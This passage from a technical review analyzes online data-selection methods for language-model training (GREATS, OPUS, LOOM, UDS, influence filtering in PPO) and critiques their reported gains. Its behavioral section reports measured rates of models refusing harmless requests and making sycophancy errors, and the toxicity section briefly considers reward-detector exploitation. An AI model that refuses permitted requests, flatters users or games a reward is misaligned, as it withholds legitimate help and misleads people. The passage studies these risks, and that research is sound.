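Test questions may also leak into the training data. Many benchmark questions and their answers appear on the web, and a method that selects documents similar to those questions would be more likely than random selection to keep any copies among its candidates. Removing near-copies of the test questions from the training pool before every run would reduce this risk.

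Wang and colleagues also evaluated their GPT-2 XL models on six benchmarks that the target set didn't cover, which makes for a fairer test of that set.

| Benchmark | Random | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, selected tasks (hard reasoning) | 9.87 | 10.44 | 11.02 |
| RACE, middle school (reading) | 24.58 | 26.04 | 25.77 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 25.19 | 26.04 | 27.50 |
| AX-b (language understanding) | 52.54 | 57.34 | 58.42 |
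| AX-g (language understanding) | 50.00 | 50.84 | 50.56 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 66.38 | 65.79 | 67.13 |
| Average | 38.09 | 39.42 | 40.07 |

OPUS beat random selection on all six tests, by an average of 1.98 points. This suggests that its benefits extend beyond its chosen tests, but the evidence is weaker than the average implies. Half the gain comes from AX-b. Guessing would score about 25% on the two reading tests and 50% on the two AX tests, so most of these models had barely learned to do them. For BBH, Wang and colleagues used only tasks on which the methods showed "meaningful separation". This can exaggerate differences because it leaves out tasks where every method did equally well.

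GREATS came second on this set, although random selection beat it on the main benchmarks for GPT-2 XL under both optimizers. Since the two methods' order reverses between an average over ten benchmarks and an average over six others, neither average is a very reliable measure of a small improvement.

### Loss on ordinary text

Loss on ordinary text varies less between runs than benchmark accuracy does. Wang and colleagues sorted web documents into ten subjects, including health, law, history and computing, and measured each model's loss on 1,000 held-out documents per subject. The table gives the averages for models trained with Muon.

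| Model and data | Random | Highest loss | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, FineWeb | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| XL, FineWeb | 3.37 | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.26 |
| Large, FineWeb-Edu | 3.62 | 3.59 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| XL, FineWeb-Edu | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.45 |

The paper labels these numbers perplexities, but they are almost certainly losses, because a perplexity of 3.4 would be implausibly good for models of this size. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 30.

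OPUS had a lower loss than random selection on all ten subjects in all four settings, with average reductions between 0.03 and 0.15. In the repeated runs of a 300-million-parameter model described earlier, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. The models and data are different, so the comparison is rough, but most of these gains look too large to be chance. Selecting for benchmark-like documents also didn't make the models worse at predicting other kinds of web text on average, though a loss averaged over a whole subject could hide damage to rare topics.

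The baselines complicate the explanation. Choosing the examples with the highest loss, which requires no target set or gradient products, gave most of the same improvement for GPT-2 XL on FineWeb but much less in the other three settings. GREATS was worse than random selection in all four settings, which is stronger evidence against that implementation than the small differences in benchmark accuracy.

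In the table, random selection on FineWeb gave nearly the same loss with GPT-2 XL as with GPT-2 Large, although XL has about twice as many parameters. This is hard to explain, because a larger model normally has a clearly lower loss after the same amount of training, and XL did score about five points higher on HellaSwag. The two models used different sequence lengths, and something in the training settings may have held back the XL baseline. If so, selection's apparent benefit for XL could come partly from compensating for a poor setting.

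### Continued pre-training of Qwen3-8B

The largest model in the OPUS experiments was Qwen3-8B-Base, which had already finished general pre-training. Wang and colleagues trained it further on text from a 3-billion-token sample of SciencePedia, a collection of scientific text. OPUS kept half of its candidates and trained the model on up to 1.5 billion tokens. The baselines were training on random text for the same number of updates, on text chosen by an offline quality classifier, and on all 3 billion tokens.

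The last of these is a proper full-batch comparison. Keeping half of a 3-billion-token collection gives the 1.5 billion tokens that OPUS used, so both methods could go through the same text once.

Wang and colleagues report that OPUS reached its best average performance after training on 0.5 billion tokens, and that it outperformed continued training on all 3 billion. They describe this as a sixfold gain in data efficiency. OPUS would have examined about 1 billion tokens by then, so the gain is closer to threefold if all examined tokens are counted.

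Neither factor means much if accuracy stopped rising that early. When a model gets no better between 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion tokens, comparing the number of tokens needed to reach a score is a poor way to judge how well it uses data. The base model already knew a lot of science, and a small amount of further training may have been enough to adapt it to the tests. Longer training could even have weakened some of its earlier abilities, in which case stopping sooner would also have helped the baselines.

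The tests were OlympicArena, a collection of difficult problems from several sciences, and SciAssess, which covers the analysis of scientific papers. On OlympicArena, OPUS improved on both the base model and random selection in most subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology. On SciAssess, its clear gains were in materials science and medicine, and it tied with the best baseline in chemistry. The quality classifier was competitive in several subjects. The models generated their answers with random sampling, which is another source of variation in the scores.

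In another demonstration, which involved no training, Wang and colleagues mixed clean FineWeb-Edu documents with spam and toxic comments in a batch of 32 and scored them with an unmodified model. OPUS selected educational prose and rejected items such as pharmacy advertisements and automatic messages about undelivered email. This is reassuring, though a conventional spam filter would also catch most of these texts.

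Four of the people behind OPUS work on the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models. Their conference talk presents the Qwen3-8B run as an experiment and does not report using OPUS to train a released model.

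## Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning experiments

Data selection can help more in fine-tuning than in pre-training, because developers often fine-tune on a broad collection of instructions when they care about only one narrow task. Nearly all the fine-tuning experiments keep a fixed share of the candidate examples. The experiments that drop examples because they have negative scores use reinforcement learning.

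### GREATS with four candidates

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on a mixed collection of instructions. At each step, GREATS drew four candidate examples and kept two, while the full-batch baseline trained on all four. The target set for Llama-2-7B was five examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. For Mistral-7B, it was ten examples from TyDiQA, a question-answering test in 11 languages.

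On nine randomly chosen MMLU subjects, average accuracy rose from 50.4% with the full batch to 54.2% with GREATS. Accuracy rose on eight subjects and stayed the same on clinical knowledge. Every subject score is an even percentage, which suggests 50 questions per subject. If so, the gain is 17 more correct answers out of 450, and each average has a standard error of more than two points.

The gain on TyDiQA was smaller, from 54.3% to 55.0%, and choosing the two examples with the highest loss gave 54.7%. Wang and colleagues report no error bars for these results and concede that the improvement on downstream tasks is "often minor".

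Wang and colleagues' loss measurements are more convincing. Test perplexity fell faster with GREATS than with any of the other methods, including one that chose the candidates closest in meaning to the target examples. That baseline is a useful control because it used the target set without computing influence. With only two target examples, GREATS also beat full-batch training on MMLU perplexity. They suggest that the test's unusual format makes it easy to recognize training examples that teach it.

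### Half of 128 candidates

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in their LOOM paper. They fine-tuned models separately on four tasks: MMLU, ScienceQA, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (tested on HumanEval). Each task's training and test data were closely related. Each selection method kept 64 of 128 candidates. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks and four random seeds.

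| Method | What it compares candidates with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | – | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | – | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| GradMatch | The whole batch | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| GREATS | Five target examples per task | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| OPUS | 256 held-out training examples | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| UDS | Recently selected examples | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| LOOM | The other 127 candidates | 56.5 | 70.9 |

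GREATS raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over the full batch on each model, but it trained on half as many examples. Choosing that half at random lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. GREATS therefore beat random selection by about two points, most of which offset the loss from the smaller batch.

The pattern was similar on five other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, where GREATS gained 0.4 or 0.5 points over the full batch and LOOM gained 1.7 to 1.9. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, however, GREATS scored 0.1 to 0.7 points below the full batch with all seven models. These differences are small, as one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points.

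The MMLU scores look oddly low. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.3% after full-batch training on MMLU's own auxiliary questions, but 64.1% in another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, after training on a mixed collection of instructions. The second test included five worked examples in each prompt, which usually helps, but the 26-point gap suggests that the first training setup worked poorly for the model. Some of the gain from selection may come from partly compensating for that setup.

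### A score with no target set

UDS (utility-diversity sampling) does well in this comparison without estimating influence. In *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2025) score each candidate from its logits, the raw numbers a model turns into next-token probabilities. The logits for a passage form a table with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary.

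The first part of the score is the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the logits are large and the rows differ from one another. If the model predicts the same word at every position, the rows are nearly identical and the norm is low. The second part is the average distance between the candidate's compressed logits and those of recently selected examples, so near-copies of recent examples score lower. UDS adds the two parts and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.

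Zou and colleagues found a strong correlation between an example's nuclear norm and how much its own loss fell after an update. This fall in loss differs from influence on a target set, because an update can lower an example's own loss without improving the model on the target task.

UDS scores examples using only a forward pass, so it backpropagates only through the examples it keeps. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for MMLU, UDS processed 2.48 examples per second, compared with 2.09 for full-batch training and 1.88 for GREATS.

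In Zou and colleagues' own tests, with batches of eight, UDS beat full-batch training by an average of 1.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. About three-quarters of the Qwen gain comes from MMLU, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 63.3% when UDS kept one example in eight. Zou and colleagues set a different selection ratio for each model and task and used it for every method. If they chose the ratios that suited UDS best, the other methods were at a disadvantage. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, UDS kept half of each batch and scored 59.6% on MMLU.

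The full-batch results in the two papers agree to within 0.06 points on all four tasks for both models, and six of the eight standard deviations are identical. Yet Zou and colleagues describe batches of 8, and Chen and colleagues describe batches of 128. Separate runs would rarely agree this closely even with the same settings. If Chen and colleagues took the full-batch figures from the earlier paper, their comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, and LOOM's lead over full-batch training is less certain. The two papers also can't independently confirm each other.

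In both comparisons, researchers were testing their own method. Still, the strong results for UDS and LOOM suggest that a separate target set adds little when the training data already comes from the task.

### When the task differs from the training data

A target set is more useful when the training data represents the task poorly. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on a mixed pool of instructions and evaluating them on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The target sets had five examples for each MMLU subject, one for each TyDiQA language and three for each BBH task.

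GREATS beat full-batch training by an average of 2.1 points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with about half a point when the training data matched the task. Most of the gain came from TyDiQA, where accuracy rose by more than four points. GREATS beat UDS by more than a point on average and essentially tied with LOOM.

Adding the target gradient to LOOM's usual comparison with the rest of the batch worked best, gaining 2.9 points on each model. The rest of the batch indicates what is typical of the training data, and the target examples add information about what the task requires.

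Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, tested smaller models on a pool of about 270,000 instructions. For Llama-3.2-1B, their method draws 32 candidates at each step and keeps 8. It first picks the candidate whose gradient has the largest dot product with the target gradient. It then subtracts that candidate's gradient from the target and picks the best match to the remainder, repeating this until it has eight. Finally, it fits nonnegative weights that bring the weighted sum of the eight gradients as close as possible to the target gradient.

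The three examples from the earlier calculation show how this works under plain SGD. With a target gradient of (2, 1), the method first picks A, whose gradient is (1, 1), leaving a remainder of (1, 0). It then picks B, whose gradient is (1, −1). Weights of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B reproduce the target exactly. The actual method also applies Adam's scaling and a small penalty on large weights.

The next table gives results at the end of training, when the selection methods had used 5% of the pool. MMLU scores are accuracies, and TyDiQA scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

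| Method | MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B | TyDiQA, Llama-3.2-1B | TyDiQA, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.1 | 45.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 |
| No selection | 28.7 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| LESS, adapted to run online | 29.7 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| GREATS | 29.6 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 42.7 |
| Filter-then-Weight | 30.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 44.8 |

On TyDiQA, every selection method in the table beat training without selection, by up to 10 points. On MMLU, selection raised Llama-3.2-1B's score by at most 2.3 points and slightly lowered Qwen3-0.6B's. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak Qwen result to the similarity between MMLU and the training pool, since both are general-purpose. Qwen also gained less than a point from any kind of fine-tuning, so selection had little to improve.

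The paper does not make clear how much data the baseline without selection used. It describes the baseline as training on all available examples, but also says that every method in this comparison was evaluated at the end of the 5% budget. If the baseline also stopped at 5%, the results show that choosing those examples well helps, but not that training on 5% of the data can beat training on all of it.

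The advantage of Filter-then-Weight over GREATS is uncertain too. It led GREATS by 1.5 points on TyDiQA with Llama-3.2-1B, but its score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. In an ablation, fitting weights without accounting for Adam lowered the average score and made results much less consistent. Allowing negative weights made training diverge within a few hundred steps, a more severe failure than LOOM had with negative weights.

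A model trained on examples chosen with Adam-aware influence scores, but not reweighted, scored 46.9 on TyDiQA, compared with 47.0 using plain SGD influence scores. Ding and colleagues found that the Adam-aware score predicts a single step much better, but it did not produce a better model here.

### Where the gains come from

Three sets of experiments compared GREATS with training without selection on MMLU and TyDiQA. The gains are in percentage points.

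| Experiment | Model | MMLU | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREATS paper | Llama-2-7B for MMLU, Mistral-7B for TyDiQA | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| LOOM paper, mixed pool | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| LOOM paper, mixed pool | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Filter-then-Weight paper | Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | +8.5 |
| Filter-then-Weight paper | Qwen3-0.6B | −0.5 | +1.6 |

The later experiments mostly showed large gains on TyDiQA and small ones on MMLU, while the GREATS paper reported the opposite. One possible reason is that GREATS originally chose from only four candidates. If one example in 20 is useful for answering questions in other languages, about 81% of batches of four contain none, compared with 19% of batches of 32. A batch of 128 almost always has several. Chen and colleagues also added Adam-aware gradients to GREATS.

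TyDiQA benefits from selection partly because the training pool is mostly English, but answer format may also matter. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B without selection raised its score from 12.7 to 38.7, which suggests that much of what it learned was how to give short answers in the expected form. Selection can use a few target examples to find training data with that form. Training on the target examples themselves would be a simple control to show how much of the gain requires influence scores.

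Mixed data can also help methods that select examples without a separate target set. Across seven models and four tasks, LOOM's gain over full-batch training tended to be larger when gradient noise varied more between examples (rank correlation 0.86). With MMLU's auxiliary training set, which combines several sources, LOOM gained 2.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the more uniform ScienceQA questions, it gained 1.4 and 0.5 points respectively, but full-batch training already scored above 93% there, which left less room for improvement.

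Using the batch as its own target works less well when one source dominates. Chen and colleagues combined the training sets for all four tasks, which left GSM8K with only about 5% of the data. LOOM then scored 54.3% on GSM8K, below the 55.1% from full-batch training. The score rose to 57.9% when they compared each example only with others from its own source and reserved each source's share of places among the selected examples. This fix requires a source label for each example.

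### Comparing methods at equal computing cost

LESS, which selects data before training, uses an especially large amount of computation to score examples. According to *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), it computes each example's LoRA gradient at several checkpoints and ranks examples by how closely their gradients match the target gradients in direction.

Scoring an example at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as training on it once, since both require a forward and a backward pass. Scoring a whole collection and then training once on the best 5% therefore takes about 1.05 times the computation of training on everything once. Using a scoring model one-tenth the size would reduce this to about 0.15 times.

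Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested this trade-off by training more than 600 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2.5% to 100% of a collection of instruction data. They counted the compute used for selection in each model's total and evaluated the models on general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

Gradient-based selection with LESS was almost never the best use of a given amount of computation. Methods that use less computation, such as BM25, usually did better. BM25 ranks training examples by the words they share with the target set, which takes almost no computation. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient-based selection becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times as large as the scoring model. It can also be worthwhile when a developer trains the same base model repeatedly for different tasks.

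The fitted curves assume that every method eventually reaches the score obtained by training on all the data, which excludes cases where leaving out harmful examples gives a better model. The finding about LESS is still credible because the measured runs do not depend on this assumption, but the estimated factor of ten may be too high for a badly mismatched pool.

*ClusterUCB* (2025) reduces the computation needed for scoring by grouping similar examples and scoring mostly those in groups that seem likely to contain influential ones. On four benchmarks, its results were comparable to those of two existing gradient-based methods, and it used much less computation.

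Online methods avoid a separate pass over the whole collection, but the computation they need still depends on the ratio of candidates to kept examples. With Llama-3.2-1B, Filter-then-Weight processes 32 candidates and 16 target examples for every 8 it trains on, six times as many examples as an ordinary update on 8.

Chen and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach the full-batch baseline's final average accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B. GREATS needed 88% of the baseline's steps but 96% of its time. LOOM needed 60% of the time and UDS 51%. A full-batch run with a shorter learning-rate schedule might also have reached nearly the same accuracy sooner, so these percentages may overstate the savings.

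### A target for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training data by writing responses to a set of prompts. A reward model or other program scores the responses, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, gives each response or action an advantage, which estimates how much better it was than the model's usual behavior in that situation. The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PPO also limits how much the model can change in one round.

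Reinforcement learning has no fixed validation loss. The goal is to raise the expected reward, which depends on responses the model has yet to write, and an average of sampled rewards is noisy. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, instead build a target from records the model produced at the start of the round. They multiply each action's log probability by its estimated advantage and average the results. If one action has an advantage of +2 and another −1, the target rises when the model becomes more likely to take the first or less likely to take the second.

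Hu and colleagues then score each record against this target with the usual dot product. The target uses the same records as the update, so it requires no extra responses.

At the start of a round, the target's gradient is nearly the average of the records' own PPO gradients, so a negative score mostly means that a record's gradient opposes the average for its round. This is close to using a batch as its own target. The same bias can keep a noisy record from being dropped, but it cannot by itself give a useful record a negative score.

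The target can also be misleading if many of the advantage estimates are wrong. Hu and colleagues saw this in a simulated driving task, where removing records with negative estimated influence sometimes did not help in rounds when ordinary PPO was making the model worse.

In the game FrozenLake, a player tries to cross a small grid without falling into holes. Many of the most harmful records from this game had the wrong advantage, such as a positive value for a move away from the goal. Filtering can therefore remove errors in the training signal even when the recorded actions are ordinary.

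### Dropping all the negative records or only some

Hu and colleagues first tested the sign rule one round at a time. They removed every record with a negative score, retrained the model from the start of that round, and compared the result with ordinary training. This filtering usually raised the return (total reward), while removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it.

They then filtered records in every round of full training runs, a method they call iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). They varied the share of records with negative estimated influence that they dropped, removing the most harmful first. The table shows the average reduction, over three runs, in the number of rounds needed to reach a given return.

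| Share of negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Dropping all the records with negative estimated influence worked best in MiniGrid, nearly best in FrozenLake and Acrobot, and much worse than dropping fewer of them in LunarLander. Hu and colleagues also found that dropping them all made training less stable and often lowered the final return. They suggest that this is because the combined influence of several records is not simply the sum of their individual influences.

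These experiments are the most direct tests of the sign rule over full training runs, and even the strictest version generally beat ordinary PPO. In the main results, IIF matched ordinary training's best performance with 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Those results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues chose the share to drop separately for each task after comparing the results, and a developer would not know the best share in advance.

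They also used IIF to make a language model less toxic. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model released in 2021, wrote 30-token continuations of short prompts, and a toxicity detector supplied the reward. Each round produced 256 responses, and ordinary PPO trained on all of them four times. The target here used the log probability of the whole response and the advantage at its last token, where the detector's reward is applied.

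IIF dropped every response with a negative score, about half of the data. This halved the training time per round, and the model needed less than half as many rounds to do better than ordinary training. Together, these reductions cut total running time to about a quarter.

This experiment comes close to discarding exactly the examples with negative estimated influence while a language model trains. But IIF scores each response only once per round, using the model from the start of the round, and keeps or discards it for all the updates in that round. It also uses scores derived for SGD, although the model trains with Adam.

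Hu and colleagues tested the models on different prompts and with a different toxicity detector, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to exploit the first detector. Lower toxicity does not show that their writing stayed useful, although PPO limits how much they can change by penalizing drift from the original model.

### Records that help in later rounds

A record that lowers the target now can still help the model later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. Some records that helped stabilize the craft looked harmful when judged over one round but proved helpful over several. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in a game.

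Liu and colleagues account for two ways a record affects training. First, it changes the model's parameters, as in the earlier formula for an example's effect on a whole run. Second, the changed model behaves differently and so collects different data. If the change makes an action more likely, that action's gradient has more weight in later rounds.

The estimates were tested on two simulated walking tasks by removing groups of records, retraining, and letting the changed model collect new data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for one-round TracIn scores. Including the second channel made almost no difference, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which may be too few for changes in the data to build up.

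The correlations are low, but a filter based on these scores, called RINSE, still improved training. It first runs ordinary PPO for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls. It then scores all the records from those rounds against the latest model, drops a fixed share of them starting with the most negative, and retrains the earlier model on the rest.

Across six control tasks, RINSE needed over 40% less new experience than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, and IIF needed about a third less. The time savings were much smaller, averaging about 12% for RINSE and about 3% for IIF, because RINSE trains twice on each group of rounds and also computes scores. Both were slower than PPO on two tasks.

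Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo. RINSE reached a given toxicity level more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF. By those figures, IIF was only about one and a half times as fast as ordinary training, whereas Hu and colleagues found a fourfold speedup. The two papers used different versions of PPO and measured speed differently, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup.

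Both language-model experiments used the same small model and the same task, with a reward that a classifier can compute from 30 tokens. Hu and colleagues leave GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models to reason, for future work. Reasoning tasks would be a harder test because one reward may apply to thousands of tokens, and a failed attempt can contain many useful steps.

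## What can be lost when examples are removed

An average benchmark score can rise while a model gets worse at a task that has little weight in the average. Filtering by influence score is prone to this problem because the scores measure only an example's effect on the target set, so a document's benefit to other tasks doesn't improve its score.

*DAiSy* contains some of the clearest measurements of this trade-off. The method trains a small linear model alongside the language model to predict each document's influence score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the document's content. The language model then trains on the documents with the highest predicted scores. The rule kept a fixed share of documents, set at values from 1/2 to 1/64, regardless of whether their scores were positive or negative.

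In one set of runs, a 124-million-parameter model was trained on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The target set was 721 web documents with high educational ratings.

| Selection ratio | Average of eight benchmarks | LAMBADA | Loss on educational web text | Loss on general web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.2 | 33.8 | 2.86 | 2.89 |
| 1/4 | 45.0 | 34.1 | 2.69 | 3.00 |
| 1/16 | 45.3 | 28.5 | 2.59 | 3.11 |
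| 1/64 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 2.54 | 3.17 |

At the strictest setting, the average score on eight benchmarks rose by more than three points, but perplexity on general web text was 32% higher than without selection. The score also fell by more than five points on LAMBADA, one of the eight benchmarks, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from a novel. For a model with 720 million parameters, the average rose by 4.0 points and the LAMBADA score fell by 6.0.

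Other filters do similar damage. Training on a conventionally filtered collection of educational documents raised the small model's loss on general web text to 3.09 and lowered its LAMBADA score to 29.4. The main cause seems to be that the data becomes narrower, regardless of the filtering method. Dropping only the examples with negative scores would often narrow the data much less than keeping one document in 64, but these runs did not test that rule.

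### Rare sources and languages

When Chen and colleagues pooled the training data for four tasks, LOOM's average score rose even though its GSM8K score fell.

| | MMLU | ScienceQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pooled training data | 71% | 9% | 5% | 14% | |
| Full batch | 38.9 | 92.4 | 55.1 | 28.2 | 53.7 |
| LOOM | 41.4 | 93.8 | 54.3 | 27.9 | 54.4 |
| LOOM with a separate target for each source | 41.2 | 93.9 | 57.9 | 29.6 | 55.7 |

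The falls are small, and the one on HumanEval equals about half a problem. But LOOM had raised the GSM8K score by 2.6 points when the model trained on GSM8K alone, so pooling the data turned that gain into a 0.8-point fall.

This happens partly because GSM8K examples are rare in each batch. Of 128 candidates, about 91 come from the MMLU training set and 7 from GSM8K, so the target for a GSM8K example contains only about six other GSM8K examples. Rarity alone does not explain the result, though. ScienceQA makes up less of the pool than the programming data, yet its score rose, probably because its multiple-choice questions resemble those in MMLU. Examples are therefore most at risk when they are both rare and unlike the majority.

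A rule that drops every example with a negative score could remove rare examples even when they do no harm. If an example's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target gradient, its true influence is close to zero, and random error makes its score negative about half the time. The rule would then drop about half of a harmless rare source but almost none of a common source with clearly positive scores.

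Chen and colleagues warn that their method could also down-weight minority dialects and uncommon viewpoints. This is plausible for the same reason, but they did not measure it.

The *DAiSy* experiments provide direct evidence that selection can make a model worse at some languages. They included models trained on web text in six languages, about half of it Chinese and 5% Italian. The target set consisted of multilingual benchmark questions, balanced across the six. With a selection ratio of 1/16, about 80% of the tokens kept were Chinese. Held-out loss improved for Chinese and got much worse for the other five languages. The average loss on held-out benchmark questions fell for the first 5 billion tokens, then rose again. The model finished about level with one trained without selection, so judging by the final average alone, selection would appear to have had no effect.

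Balancing the target did not balance the selection, because a rule that keeps the highest-scoring examples takes more from whichever group has more of them. The stricter the rule, the more a small difference between groups skews the selection. Suppose two languages supply equal amounts of text, with average scores of 0.5 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The higher-scoring language would make up 58% of the data after dropping examples with negative scores, 60% after keeping the top half, and 73% after keeping the top sixteenth.

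Selecting by embedding similarity can skew the data more than selecting by influence. When the researchers chose the documents whose embeddings were most similar to the target's, 48% of the tokens in one run were Portuguese, although the candidates were evenly divided among the six languages.

The topics of the English documents also shifted. When the target was questions from science and common-sense benchmarks, scientific and academic text made up 16% of the training data at a selection ratio of 1/4 and 37% at 1/64. Some of the text lost in such a shift is of little use to most developers. The educational target, for example, removed most shop listings and pages written to attract search engines.

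### How a target set can mislead

A target set can make useful data look harmful if it is too small or covers too little, and these two problems need different remedies.

A small set of target texts gives a noisy target gradient, so a useful example can be discarded by chance. Suppose an example's dot product with the gradient of a single target text has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 across texts. The example is useful on average, but if its score is the average over five randomly chosen texts, the score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 and a 33% chance of being negative. With 80 texts, the chance is about 4%.

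Influence scores based on a narrow target set can mislead however large the set is, because they measure influence only on that kind of text. When Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text as the target, the estimated influence of general web pages soon changed from helpful to harmful, then settled near zero. A sign rule would have removed much of this text during the harmful stage. That might suit a model meant only for mathematics, but the scores were not evidence that the pages were bad.

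*Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work on a method called BIDS, which found that selecting instruction-tuning examples by influence alone tends to favor some tasks and neglect other abilities.

Reusing one target set for a whole run also risks overfitting to it. The model never trains on the target texts, but thousands of decisions about what to keep depend on them. Their average gradient reflects their particular wording and subjects as well as what they share with similar texts. If the program uses the same five texts at every step, it keeps favoring training examples that match the same accidental features. Drawing new texts from a large pool at each step, as OPUS does, lets many of these accidental effects cancel out. Comparing the fall in loss on the target texts with the fall on new texts from the same source is a direct check for overfitting.

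*DAiSy* describes the multilingual run as overfitting, but the changes by language suggest that something else caused much of the damage. Performance also fell on benchmark questions that the selector had not used, mainly in the languages that were losing training data. Giving the selector more questions of the same kind might not have helped.

Making the target as broad as the training data avoids most of the distortion, but can also remove the benefit. When the target was 976 ordinary FineWeb documents across 16 topics, the selected text had nearly the natural mix of topics. The 124-million-parameter model's average benchmark score was between 42.7 and 43.6, compared with 43.2 without selection, and its loss on general web text was slightly higher.

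A target chosen for quality across all six languages worked better. With the same selection ratio of 1/16, Chinese made up 25% to 30% of the kept tokens, and Spanish and German about 20% each. Loss fell on both the multilingual benchmarks and ordinary web text, so strict selection doesn't always reduce general ability. The target has to be better than the average training document without being much narrower.

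### Changes in behavior

Two fine-tuned models can answer test questions equally well but behave differently toward users. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on subsets of a pool of about 300,000 examples covering general instructions, mathematics, code, advice and safety. Each selection method kept 10% of the tokens, and each result is an average over three runs.

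| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Answer length (tokens) | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Highest quality rating | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |

Models trained on examples selected by loss and models trained on examples selected by quality differ by less than a point in task score, but by eight points in how often they refuse harmful requests. Choosing highly rated examples made the model safer on harmful requests, but also wordier and more likely to refuse harmless ones.

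The selected data explains some of these changes. Long answers were 1.68 times as common among the examples with high quality ratings as in the whole pool, and refusals were 1.47 times as common. The loss selector picked 1.31 times the usual share of answers that agreed with the user's premise. But it also picked more refusals than usual, and the model trained on its selection refused fewer harmful requests. Counting a behavior in the training data therefore does not reliably predict whether the model will show more or less of it.

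The summary score in this experiment also has a problem. Zeng and colleagues combine the changes on eight measures into one number, and they say each change is expressed in units of the variation between random runs. Their largest value is 0.57. If that description is accurate, no measure moved by even one standard deviation, and none of the shifts would be distinguishable from chance. Either the scale differs from the one described, or the behavioral evidence is weaker than it looks.

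They did not test an influence-based selector, but their reasoning applies to one because a target set constrains only the behavior that affects its loss. With a target gradient of (2, 1), an example with gradient (1, −2) has a first-order score of zero. Training on that example could make the model much more or less likely to refuse, and its score would still be zero. A target set of mathematics questions contains no dangerous requests, so its loss is a poor indicator of changes in how the model handles them.

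*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by the same three researchers, examines fine-tuning in several stages. A model trained on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety in turn, using a quarter of the data at each stage. One selector chose examples with large gradients or with gradients close to the current batch's. The model trained on those examples scored 62.4 on the current stage, compared with 58.2 under random selection. But its scores on earlier stages dropped by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 4.8 under random selection, and its score on its worst task was 41.7, compared with 49.8.

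That selector had no separate target set, so the result is only indirect evidence about influence scores. The paper also identifies the model only as "8B-class", which makes the experiment hard to reproduce. The concern is still reasonable, because examples that are redundant for the current task may preserve an earlier skill, and influence scores computed on a target set from the current task don't measure that benefit.

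### Removing unsafe examples

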